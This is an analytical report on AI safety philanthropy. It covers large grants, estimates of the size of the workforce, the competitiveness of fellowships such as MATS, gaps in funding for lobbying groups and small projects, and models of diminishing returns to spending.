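Resolution itself is not confident that this will work in time. AI models make mistakes, and errors of judgement about which question to pursue can be very hard to catch. MATS Research found in interviews that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and created work that others had to redo. At least for now, computing power seems to make experienced people more productive without replacing them. A team with plenty of computing power but no good lead could produce many worthless results.

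Funders can tell useful spending from waste by comparing the cost of each extra experiment with its value. Suppose a researcher who costs $400,000 a year runs ten useful experiments with $100,000 of computing power, a total of $50,000 per experiment. With $500,000 of computing power, the same researcher might run 30. The extra 20 would cost only $20,000 each, so the field's capacity would clearly have grown. But if the researcher had time to check only five more, each would cost $80,000, and a funder would need to decide whether they were worth that much.

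Coefficient Giving has protected itself against part of this risk. Of Resolution's grant of up to $160 million, $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, so Resolution may not receive the full amount if it cannot recruit or has no good use for the computers. This is a sensible way to make a large grant when nobody knows how fast the recipient can grow. If Resolution receives the $52 million, however, outsiders will need its headcount and computing spending to know whether it hired more people or bought more computing power for its existing staff.

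## Are there too few strong applicants for the jobs?

Resolution, FAR AI and the other organisations that won large grants have to hire from a small field. Employers say they struggle to find strong candidates, yet the field's training programmes turn away thousands of people a year. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work on AI safety, so it is hard to say how quickly the field is growing.

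### Counting the workforce

Abramovitch's calculation about grantmakers started from McAleese's estimates of the workforce. In the forum discussion *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese put it at about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, about 600 worked in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work.

For the 2025 count, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. His lists contain small errors, some overcounting and others undercounting. Apart Research, for example, is on the technical list once with 10 people and again with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 McAleese listed. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought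 perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The same researcher raised the bigger problem that McAleese mainly counted people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety. That leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups, and McAleese agreed that he was missing people. A grantmaker who commented on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thought McAleese had also undercounted company staff. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic has since reported that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship for safety researchers, and that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work on safety full-time. If that share applies to all 200, the fellowship alone has supplied about 70 staff.

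Kairos and Constellation, two nonprofits that run training programmes, gave a much higher count in April 2026. They wrote that the field had "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles, but did not explain how they reached these numbers.

McAleese's totals imply that the workforce grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, but some of this growth probably comes from his 2025 list being more complete. He estimated the whole non-technical workforce at 100 in 2022, yet about 290 of the people on his 2025 non-technical list worked at organisations founded by 2022. Those organisations may have grown, but it seems unlikely that such a mixed group, which includes several university centres, nearly tripled its staff in three years. His technical estimates rose from 300 to 600, or about 26 percent a year.

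Grants grew faster than any of these rates. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together granted nearly five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while a workforce growing at 40 percent a year would have doubled over the same period.

The next table divides private grants ($508 million in 2025 and a forecast $1.60 billion in 2026) by a low and a high count of the workforce. The low count for 2026 is Abramovitch's extrapolation from McAleese. The high count is based on reading "a few thousand" as 3,500 people in total and assuming the same growth since 2025.

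| | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| People in 2025 | 1,100 | 2,750 |
| People in 2026 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| Private grants per person, 2025 | $460,000 | $185,000 |
| Private grants per person, 2026 (forecast) | $1.14m | $460,000 |

On either count, grants per person would rise about 2.5 times in a year. If Coefficient Giving alone met its forecast and the other funders made no grants beyond those already traced, grants per person would still rise by about two-thirds.

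These figures differ from salaries because some grants cover several years or pay for computing power, and many of the people counted work for companies or governments. But how well staffed the field looks depends heavily on which count is used. A well-paid researcher with some computing power could easily cost $460,000 a year. At $1.14 million per person, much of the money would be unspent until more people were hired.

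### Thousands of applicants

MATS publishes more about its applicants than the other large programmes do. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). By 2025 MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2025*), and it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

| Summer cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Share of applicants accepted |
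|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no figure | 31 | 7 | no figure |
| 2023 | 460 | about 60 | no figure | 13% |
| 2025 | no figure | 98 | 57 | no figure |
| 2026 | 2,203 | 120 planned | 100 | 5.7% |

Applications grew almost fivefold between 2023 and 2026, while places only doubled. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers for the 2026 cohort, and its *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 applicants had accepted one by the time it was written. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) had heard that the acceptance rate for the previous winter cohort was 8 percent.

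At MATS, the number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. The program had more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and was due to have 1.2 in 2026. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part. McAleese's 2023 guess that mentors were the limiting factor therefore looks weaker now, at least for MATS. But mentoring someone for a summer is a much smaller commitment than managing them for years, so employers may still be short of people willing to manage.

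Other programmes have grown too. Anthropic planned its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Pivotal Research takes about 25 fellows at a time in London, and OpenAI started its own pilot in September 2026. Constellation runs Astra, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with senior mentors. Anthropic, Astra and LASR Labs, another London programme, do not seem to publish how many people apply.

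Drawing on research she had not yet published, Żurek (2026) reported in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The rate is this low partly because people apply repeatedly. In the summer 2026 round, 569 of MATS's applicants had applied before (MATS, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*), and people often apply to several programmes in a year. Adding up every programme's rejections would therefore greatly overstate the number of people turned away.

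### Where the graduates go

Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is more than the low estimate of how many people work in the field.

The programmes with published results report high employment. According to MATS, 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Constellation says that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort work full-time in AI safety.

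If the low count of 1,400 people is right, these placement rates cannot apply to every fellowship. Growth of 40 percent a year would add about 560 jobs, but placing 75 percent of 2,000 graduates would require 1,500 jobs. The low count may miss many jobs. Some graduates also attend two or three programmes before they find work, and the graduate total includes people on part-time courses who may not want a job in the field. The less selective programmes probably place far fewer people, but few of them publish their results.

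Even the best figures don't show how much difference a programme made. A fellowship that accepts 6 percent of applicants may choose people who would have found a job anyway. MATS also warns that its alumni survey is voluntary, so successful alumni are more likely to answer.

### Why employers reject so many people

The surplus applicants are mostly junior researchers, and organisations often have too few senior people to supervise them. A fellowship gives an employer some evidence that a candidate can work alone, but some hiring managers told MATS Research that three months was too short to tell whether someone could do well without close supervision. They also put little weight on ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students. Some suggested four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

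Kairos and Constellation wrote that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts in areas such as programme management may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the basic requirements. They were announcing a residency for people in these roles, so they had an interest in stressing the gap. Besides competence, their requirements included strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. They thought finance, legal and personnel staff could do without that knowledge, but that a programme manager needs it to notice good opportunities.

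These requirements rule out many experienced people. Żurek wrote that organisations looking for senior operations staff mostly find either committed juniors or seniors with no particular commitment to the cause. She also wrote that almost no groups of candidates outside AI safety had experience in field-building. When questioned, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since their job titles seldom mention field-building. Another commenter disagreed, saying that the environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of such experience and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. If that commenter is right, employers could reduce the shortage by searching more widely.

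Experienced people may also find it harder to meet the entry requirements than students do. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes volunteering, writing in public and months of study as barriers for people who have families to support. One of the writer's career mentors was leaving the field because she needed an income.

Selecting from thousands of applicants takes a lot of time for both the program and the applicants. For summer 2026, MATS used an AI model to remove clearly unsuitable applications and score the rest, which left 804 people for mentors to review. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. One unsuccessful applicant to the previous cohort, Yeedrag, spent 22 hours applying, including four on the general form and 13 on applications to particular mentors. If every summer 2026 applicant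 spent four hours on the general form, and the 804 each spent 13 hours on applications to mentors, the total would be about 19,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

All this effort predicts later performance only moderately well. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings of the people it admitted, depending on the cohort. Among admitted fellows, scores on a coding test had almost no relation to these ratings, although a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time.

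The test may still have been useful, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom had good scores, and a test can screen out weak applicants without being able to rank the strong ones. But the finding suggests that luck decides many of the close cases. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes how its writer got into MATS after rejections from Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of the nine MATS groups they had applied to.

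### The rejected applicants' complaint

Some applicants think employers have created the shortage themselves. An anonymous commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that organisations announce a shortage of people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then tell those they reject that there were too many applicants or too little money. The commenter accepted that most applications may be poor, but estimated that at least ten qualified people apply for each post. The commenter argued that an employer that rejects all of them for lack of "fit" isn't short of talent.

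The complaint has some support from Żurek, who found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Of the roughly 15 to 20 policy and governance programmes she counted, most received plenty of applications, but at least a few left places empty, evidently because they preferred that to lowering their standards. Żurek had been in the field for only four months and based this on unpublished research, so the number of empty places is unknown.

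Employers reply that a weak hire uses up managers' time. Muehlhauser said this of Coefficient Giving, which had more than 1,500 applicants for its grantmaking and generalist jobs. This can be a good reason to leave a post empty. Suppose a research lead has 12 hours a week for supervision. A strong junior needs three hours and produces ten units of work, while a weak one needs six and produces five. If the lead can find only three strong juniors, they produce 30 units and leave three hours free, which is too little time to supervise a weak fourth. Replacing one strong junior with a weak one would cut the total to 25.

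Now suppose the best rejected applicant also needs three hours but produces seven units. Leaving the post empty then loses seven units of work. Applicants and employers disagree mainly about how good this person is, and neither side has much evidence, because employers rarely see how rejected applicants would have done.

If MATS admits people from its waiting list, it can compare how mentors rate them with how mentors rate the fellows who got the first offers. Employers could run a stronger test by choosing at random among candidates close to their standard, then recording what each new employee produced and how many hours of supervision they needed. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post proposed a similar test, choosing at random among everyone above a set bar. If the runners-up did about as well as the favourites and took no more of their managers' time, employers should lower their standards,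 but if they took twice as much time, employers would have been right to leave posts empty.

Referring good candidates elsewhere would be a cheaper improvement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, examined rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that many sent the same letter to people who had narrowly missed a place and people who had no chance. ML4Good, which runs training courses, has seven versions of its letter. It puts near misses on a waiting list and encourages overqualified applicants to teach instead. The post also proposed that programmes send their near misses directly to one another, but said they were unlikely to trust each other's judgement enough to do so.

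### The pull of frontier developers

Nonprofits compete with frontier developers for the strongest candidates. The pay gap begins with fellowships, before the first job. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), compared with $8,400 a month at Astra (Constellation, *Astra Fellowship*). For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus housing and meals. The longer-term gap is in company shares, which nonprofits cannot offer.

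Companies also have an advantage in hiring the people they train. More than a third of past Anthropic fellows have taken jobs at the company, after working with its staff for months. Anthropic paid for the training, so this is a reasonable return. It would matter more to donors if most graduates of nonprofit programmes also went to companies, because they would then be paying for company recruitment.

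The published figures don't show whether this happens. Constellation lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the employers of Astra's first cohort, along with nonprofits and two government institutes, but doesn't say how many fellows went to each. MATS's 75 percent figure doesn't separate companies from other employers. A breakdown by type of employer, one year and three years after each cohort, would answer the question.

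Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor MATS fellows, some of whom will go on to work elsewhere. A researcher who moves to a company may do valuable safety work there, with access to models that outsiders cannot study. But that researcher can no longer act as an independent check on the company, and a nonprofit that loses an experienced lead may have to cancel several junior posts.

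Companies draw on different candidates for different vacancies. MATS Research found that developers rely heavily on their own engineers to put safety methods into products, because the work requires years of industry experience and knowledge of the company's systems. Fellows compete mainly for separate safety research jobs. Information security is an exception. Żurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies required security skills. She found that very few programmes teach these skills to people entering AI safety.

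### Junior research and AI tools

Much of the work organisations now give junior researchers is running experiments on someone else's ideas. MATS Research found strong demand in late 2025 for people who do this quickly. But the organisations it interviewed expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. Teams at some frontier developers said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build entire software features without help.

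This is evidence only of what managers expect. MATS Research did not measure how many junior posts had disappeared, and the report's author said that the developers still wanted people to run experiments. Training programmes have also kept expanding. In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three, and its autumn fellows were to receive $8,000 a month for computing power, more than their stipend. But a fellowship is not a job, so programmes could keep growing for a while after employers started hiring fewer juniors.

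AI tools may ease the shortage of supervisors by letting one lead do work that once needed several juniors. But if organisations stop hiring juniors, fewer people will gain the experience to become leads. Kairos and Constellation already think additional researchers outside the top 10 percent bring smaller benefits than before, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. MATS has responded in part by adding a track for founders and field-builders, whose work AI may take longer to replace.

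## Which work is still short of money?

Established research groups and training programmes can now often raise money faster than they can hire. Raising money has been harder for lobbying groups, people with small projects, and organisations whose work the field's main donor would rather not fund. Part of the gap dates from June 2024, when that donor narrowed what it would support.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

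Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants and, by default, would not enter new ones. Oliver Habryka estimated that it was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so the cuts probably came to less than $30 million a year across all causes. Good Ventures' leaders had underestimated how much time each new area would take, and the foundation said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

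Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the replies to *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum post in which Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy passed on the news. He felt responsible for what grantees did but could not know them all. He also cited stress, damage to his reputation and lost political influence. He preferred to "leave potential value on the table" and hoped that other donors would step in. If his explanation is right, the former grantees were short of money because the donors had too little attention to give them.

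Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, tried to describe the gap around the end of 2024. He had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so he had seen who was applying elsewhere. By his account, Good Ventures had stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and on other problems that would remain even if AI were safely aligned
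- the rationality community, a network around the forum LessWrong that has long worried about AI risk
- outreach to high-school students

Todd guessed that groups in these areas could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's round.

A difference that large would mean some money was misallocated. Suppose most research groups can get a grant if they produce ten units of good per $1,000, while a group in an abandoned area needs to produce 20. A project in the abandoned area that produces 15 would then go unfunded, even though it is better than some of the research that gets money. Todd's multiple is one recommender's judgement, and he was writing to encourage donations. But SFF gave over $19 million in that round, more than its target of $5 million to $15 million, and he thought this still left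 gaps.

Other donors replaced some of the lost money, mostly for work outside AI safety. In late 2024, a few affected groups answered the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The Navigation Fund had agreed to support work on insects and shrimp through 2026. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had raised some money for digital sentience but had no long-term commitments. Leaf, which works with high-school students, was short of money partly because of the shift and knew of no funder that had replaced it.

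Luke Muehlhauser did not think money was the problem for right-of-center policy groups. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for this work, although Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some of it. His team at Open Philanthropy had searched for years and found only a few opportunities that met its bar for funding. Habryka replied that Good Ventures' withdrawal discouraged people from starting such groups, and that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do the work. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Muehlhauser was defending his team's record and Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had lost its funding. Both could be right, because a funder's earlier decisions may have driven good applicants away. In that case, a public promise of several years' money would attract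 more of them than another search.

Some of the support has since come back. In an October 2025 addition to *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation said it was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. Moskovitz's giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons in 2026 also takes less of his time, because outside evaluators choose much of what gets funded.

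Several groups that Todd had recommended for extra money have also raised large sums. FAR AI was one, and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to the 2026 forum post *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*. Todd had guessed that donors would cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. He was about right for research and training, although much of the money came from Good Ventures after all.

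### Charities and lobbying groups

According to the same 2026 post, little of this money has gone to political work. US tax law is part of the reason. A charity with 501(c)(3) status can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, and can take part in campaigns if social welfare remains its main purpose, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations can fund 501(c)(4) organisations only for non-partisan work and under stricter rules. Most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can give them little or nothing, according to the post.

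New AI wealth might not help lobbying groups, because Anthropic's employees will give many of their shares to charities and donor-advised funds, and the company's Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying.

The post supports its case by comparing budgets. The next table gives its main figures, with a later total for Anthropic's gifts. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

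| Organisation | Amount | What the money is |
|---|---|---|
| 11 large technology companies | over $105m | Federal lobbying in 2025, including subjects other than AI |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | Lobbying in 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 | Lobbying in 2025 |
| Leading the Future | $125m | Funds held by an industry-backed super PAC |
| Public First Action | $40m | Anthropic's gifts in 2026 |

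The $105 million covers 11 companies' lobbying on every subject, so comparing it with the $310,000 one safety group spent lobbying on a single subject exaggerates the gap. OpenAI alone is a fairer comparison, and it spent almost ten times as much as the Action Fund. But the industry's spending doesn't show how much more money the safety groups could use well, which depends on how many good lobbyists they could hire and how many more lawmakers would listen.

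Anthropic's gifts also weaken the claim that all political work is short of money. The post counted $20 million for Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, but the total later reached $40 million. Canelakes classed the money as policy spending rather than charity. The $40 million is about 130 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, and almost a third of Leading the Future's funds.

How this money can be used is less clear. According to the post, Public First Action could not use the first $20 million in the 2026 midterm elections. Yet the group passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. That money may have come from other donors, but the group does not have to name them, so outsiders cannot check. Some Anthropic staff also give directly to candidates, in donations that Transformer's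 *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* described as unusually large in scale. None of this money pays for staff at smaller lobbying groups.

Lobbying groups also differed in how much they needed money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a list from October 2025, described the Action Fund and PauseAI US as actively looking for funding. A commenter on the list believed that the AI Policy Network already had enough for most of 2026. ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers in four countries, accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026. It may still need money, but it is evidently not desperate for small donations.

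### Is tax law the real obstacle?

A commenter on the 2026 post agreed that advocacy lacked money but doubted that legal form explained it. He named several charities that do advocacy, including PauseAI US and Palisade (also on Scott Alexander's list of groups that could use more money), and said nearly all of them were short of money too. In his view, most large funders dislike campaigns about extinction from AI, though SFF is an exception. If he is right, a donor who looks only at tax status will overlook some groups that need money.

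Coefficient Giving funds a good deal of policy research but very little lobbying, at least according to its public records, which leave out grants by most of the other donors it advises. The post's author had searched 158 of its 2025 grants for the word "policy" and found three. Another commenter named five others worth more than $1 million each, including grants to GovAI, a research centre, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The author replied that these recipients were all charities. The only large 501(c)(4) grant the author had found was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

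A shortage of capable people could also explain the small budgets, as it does elsewhere in the field. One reader of the post, who had five or six years of lobbying experience in Britain, had found only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. This single case suggests that some experienced people are available but the organisations to employ them are missing. The evidence from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, is more mixed. It closed after established donors declined to keep it going, but it had also made hiring mistakes.

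For an individual donor, the tax cost of choosing a lobbying group over a charity is smaller than it looks. The post gives the example of someone with an income of $5 million who plans to give $1 million to a charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the first $25,000 of that gift (0.5 percent of income) earns no federal deduction. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35 percent, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, the same as giving $658,750 to a lobbying group, which isn't deductible. The lobbying group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. State taxes can raise that figure, and the calculation doesn't cover gifts of shares, which many Anthropic employees will make.

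The post also reports an estimate from Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving. He estimates that donations to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as donations to the best 501(c)(4) groups. The post's author had not checked the figure, and without a published calculation it should carry little weight.

### Did small applicants lose a funder or change funders?

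For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known place for individuals to apply for funding without an introduction. Its grantmaking collapsed in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Manifund gives the following figures for the fund and for the two platforms that now make the most small grants.

| Funder | A typical year up to 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5–6m, 100–200 grants | $1.2m, 20 grants | $0.7m, 13 grants |
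| Manifund | no figure | $6m, 144 grants | $7.05m, about 167 projects |
| BlueDot Impact | almost none | almost none | $9.1m, about 1,250 grants |

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout chart shows $1.5 million across 18 grants for 2026. Both figures are far below what the fund used to give, though its public database is slow to add grants.

A lack of donations does not seem to have caused the collapse. The fund was nearly out of money in mid-2023, but by that December donors had given enough to claim all of a $3.5 million matching offer from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Funds, its parent organisation. When the fund closed, it still held about $3.7 million, three times what it had granted in 2025. Unless most of that money arrived in 2026, the fund could have made many more grants.

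The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lacked people who wanted to run it. In 2023 its chair, who had joined Open Philanthropy's staff, planned to step down, and EA Funds expected the post to be hard to fill. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead wrote that the managers had more valuable things to do and that other funders now made many grants of the same kind. He also described legal difficulties, because the grants he was keenest on often went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these created the most work and risk for the charity that housed the fund.

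About a quarter of the remaining money went to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head, unlike the old one, where people with other jobs made the grants. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It started with about $1 million and says it could use several times more, though it has an incentive to say this because it is asking for donations. By November it had published no grants, and it warned on its application form that replies would be slower than usual.

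Most of the rest was to go through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs. He was also one of the old fund's managers, and a commenter on the closing announcement pointed out that waiving the platform's fees did not remove the conflict of interest. In such a small field, the people choosing grants were likely to be friends or former colleagues of some recipients.

The three funders in the table together gave about $7 million in 2025 and $17 million in the first ten months of 2026. Small applicants as a group lost a funder in 2025 and gained a larger one in 2026, but the new money suits different people. BlueDot's average grant is about $7,200, which might pay for an event, some computing power or a few weeks of work. The Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime average was about $43,000, enough to support one person for several months. BlueDot also offers career transition grants, generally from $20,000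 up to $200,000, and decides on them in 12 days on average. Some of BlueDot's money goes to biosecurity, and part of BlueDot's future growth will be money moved from Coefficient Giving, whose programme for career changers it took over.

Manifund's grants are about $42,000 each, much closer in size to the old fund's. But $2.8 million of its 2026 total came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, up from $1.75 million in 2025. Excluding that money, Manifund moved about $4.3 million in each period, so giving from its other donors has hardly grown. Its proposals are also public, which doesn't suit people who haven't told their employer they want to leave, or policy projects that depend on discretion. The Transformative AI Fund can keep sensitive grants private, so these applicants have the most to lose if it fails to raise more.

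Ordinary donors have also had trouble replacing funds that are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organisation had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund and a Longview fund, both closing in 2026, to spend its donors' money on catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. At least part of the money the organisation receives from October 2026 will therefore wait until its next evaluations finish in 2027. Small AI safety projects could be short of money during those months while donations meant for such work go unspent.

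### The value of a second donor

Even a well-funded group may want another donor. Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80 percent of their funding from it. Berger called this reliance on one funder a "structural risk" when he announced the 2024 cuts. A group with a $5 million budget that loses a donor providing 80 percent of it has $1 million left and has to lay off most of its staff, even if its work is excellent.

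Todd argued that a donor who reduces this dependence can do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures itself. That depends on how the main donor reacts. If a second donor gives the group $1 million and the main donor keeps its grant at $4 million, the group can do more work. If the main donor cuts its grant to $3 million, the group's funding is more secure but no larger, and the main donor has $1 million to spend elsewhere. When Coefficient Giving has more money than staff time, that $1 million may go unused for a while. A second donor who wants more than stability should ask the group what its main funder plans to do.

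The source of the second donor's money also matters for groups that judge AI companies. The foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund has supported Apollo Research. When the fund opened in September 2026, the foundation's managing director called for "more independent capital" and invited other funders to join her.

### Giving before the new money arrives

Some people in the field want existing donors to give much more now, before AI-company wealth reaches charities. For example, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that large donors will look for organisations that can already use large grants, and that those organisations will exist only if someone has paid for their first months. The post cites Nan Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows to a useful size in time.

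A hypothetical example shows how much early grants could be worth. Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to each of 20 new projects, and 19 fail. The other becomes an organisation that, by 2028, can use $3 million a year above the funding bar. The donor has spent $1 million and added $3 million a year to the field's absorptive capacity. If the donor instead gave the $1 million in 2028, when other donors have plenty of money, it might only replace funding that a group could have raised anyway.

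The argument for giving early is strongest for work that takes years to build or that richer donors will avoid. A lobbying group needs time to earn lawmakers' trust, and much of the new wealth will be in accounts that can't fund it. The argument is weaker for an established research group, which may have no room for more staff this year. Waiting also lets donors learn more about which projects work. Todd favoured giving early but acknowledged that better opportunities might come later if alignment research becomes able to use very large sums.

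People who argue for this funding often work in the areas they want donors to support, and the Transformative AI Fund would receive some of the money. Their plan also relies on later donors to take over. Without them, a new organisation could run out of money just as it starts to do good work. Early donors can limit that risk by paying for a complete piece of work, so that the grantee has a finished result even if nobody else contributes.

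## How fast do returns fall, and could the field use several billion dollars a year?

Giving before the new money arrives makes the most sense if returns fall as spending grows, as they usually do when funders pay for the best projects first. Estimates of how fast returns fall in AI safety are largely guesswork. Simple models produce very different rates, and funders' statements about their own standards help only a little in choosing between them.

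### Three possible curves

The usual starting point is a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of spending adds the same value. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that this curve should roughly fit any area with many different problems to solve. His example was American drug research, where new approvals came at a fairly steady rate while spending grew exponentially, though he accepted that the pattern could have other causes.

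If V is the total value of the work, S is spending and k is a constant, then:

V = k ln(S)

value of the last dollar = k / S

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit $1 billion in 2026. Since 168 divided by 1,000 is about 0.17, the last dollar of 2026 would do about 17 percent as much good as the last dollar of 2024. The average for the extra $832 million would be higher, about 36 percent, because its first dollars would go to projects almost as good as the ones already funded.

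Returns fall more slowly on other curves. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a forum post, reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a flatter curve for the charities GiveWell recommends. On both curves, the value of the last dollar is proportional to 1/S^η, where S is total spending and the exponent η (eta) sets how steeply returns fall. The logarithmic curve has η = 1. The table shows the last dollar's value at each spending level as a percentage of its value at $168 million.

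| Curve | Last dollar at $1bn | Average dollar between $168m and $1bn | Last dollar at $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 17% | 36% | 3% |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 41% | 58% | 18% |
| The one used for GiveWell's charities (η = 0.375) | 51% | 66% | 28% |

At $5 billion, the last dollar on the flattest curve does about eight times as much good as on the logarithmic one, so the choice of curve matters more than any other input to the calculation. Returns fall steeply if a few projects are superb and the rest are much worse, and slowly if there are many decent projects only slightly worse than the best. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still preferred his own model for research breakthroughs, but thought a flatter curve might suit the funding of research, since there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, "especially if you advertise that you're willing to pay for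 it". He also cited a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and something closer to a square root in young ones. AI safety is young, but the study counted first-rate contributors, which is an uncertain measure of progress.

All three curves hold the stock of good opportunities fixed. In the logarithmic model, k measures that stock. If k had grown sixfold since 2024, the last dollar would be worth as much as it was then, but growth that large seems unlikely. If opportunities had grown in step with a workforce expanding by 40 percent a year, they would have roughly doubled in two years, and the last dollar of 2026 would be worth about 34 percent of the last dollar of 2024. More capable AI models may also have added opportunities by giving researchers more worrying behaviour to study and better tools for studying it.

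Returns could also stay high if funders managed to increase all of the field's inputs at once, not only money. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review, found that university departments sometimes have increasing returns when all their inputs grow together, and that national research spending usually does. But in AI safety, money has grown much faster than the number of people who can lead a team, so the field is more like a department whose budget triples while its number of professors stays the same.

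Starting from 2024 probably makes the fall look larger than it was. Berger thought that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety that year, so its last dollar may have been far more valuable than the minimum needed to justify a grant, and a project 17 percent as good could still be worth funding. The calculation also covers only one funder, while returns depend on what everyone spends. Private grants for the whole field are forecast to rise from about $508 million in 2025 to $1.60 billion in 2026, which on the logarithmic curve would cut the value of the last dollar to 32 percent of its 2025 level.

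### Why shorter timelines favour spending now

A grant that does little good per dollar in 2026 may still do more good than the same grant made in 2028. If there is a 30 percent chance that very advanced AI arrives before a 2028 grant can have any effect, that grant would have to do 1.43 times as much good in the remaining cases to match the 2026 grant. New organisations also need time to hire and plan, which is why Coefficient Giving considers money received today worth more to grantees than money arriving in two years.

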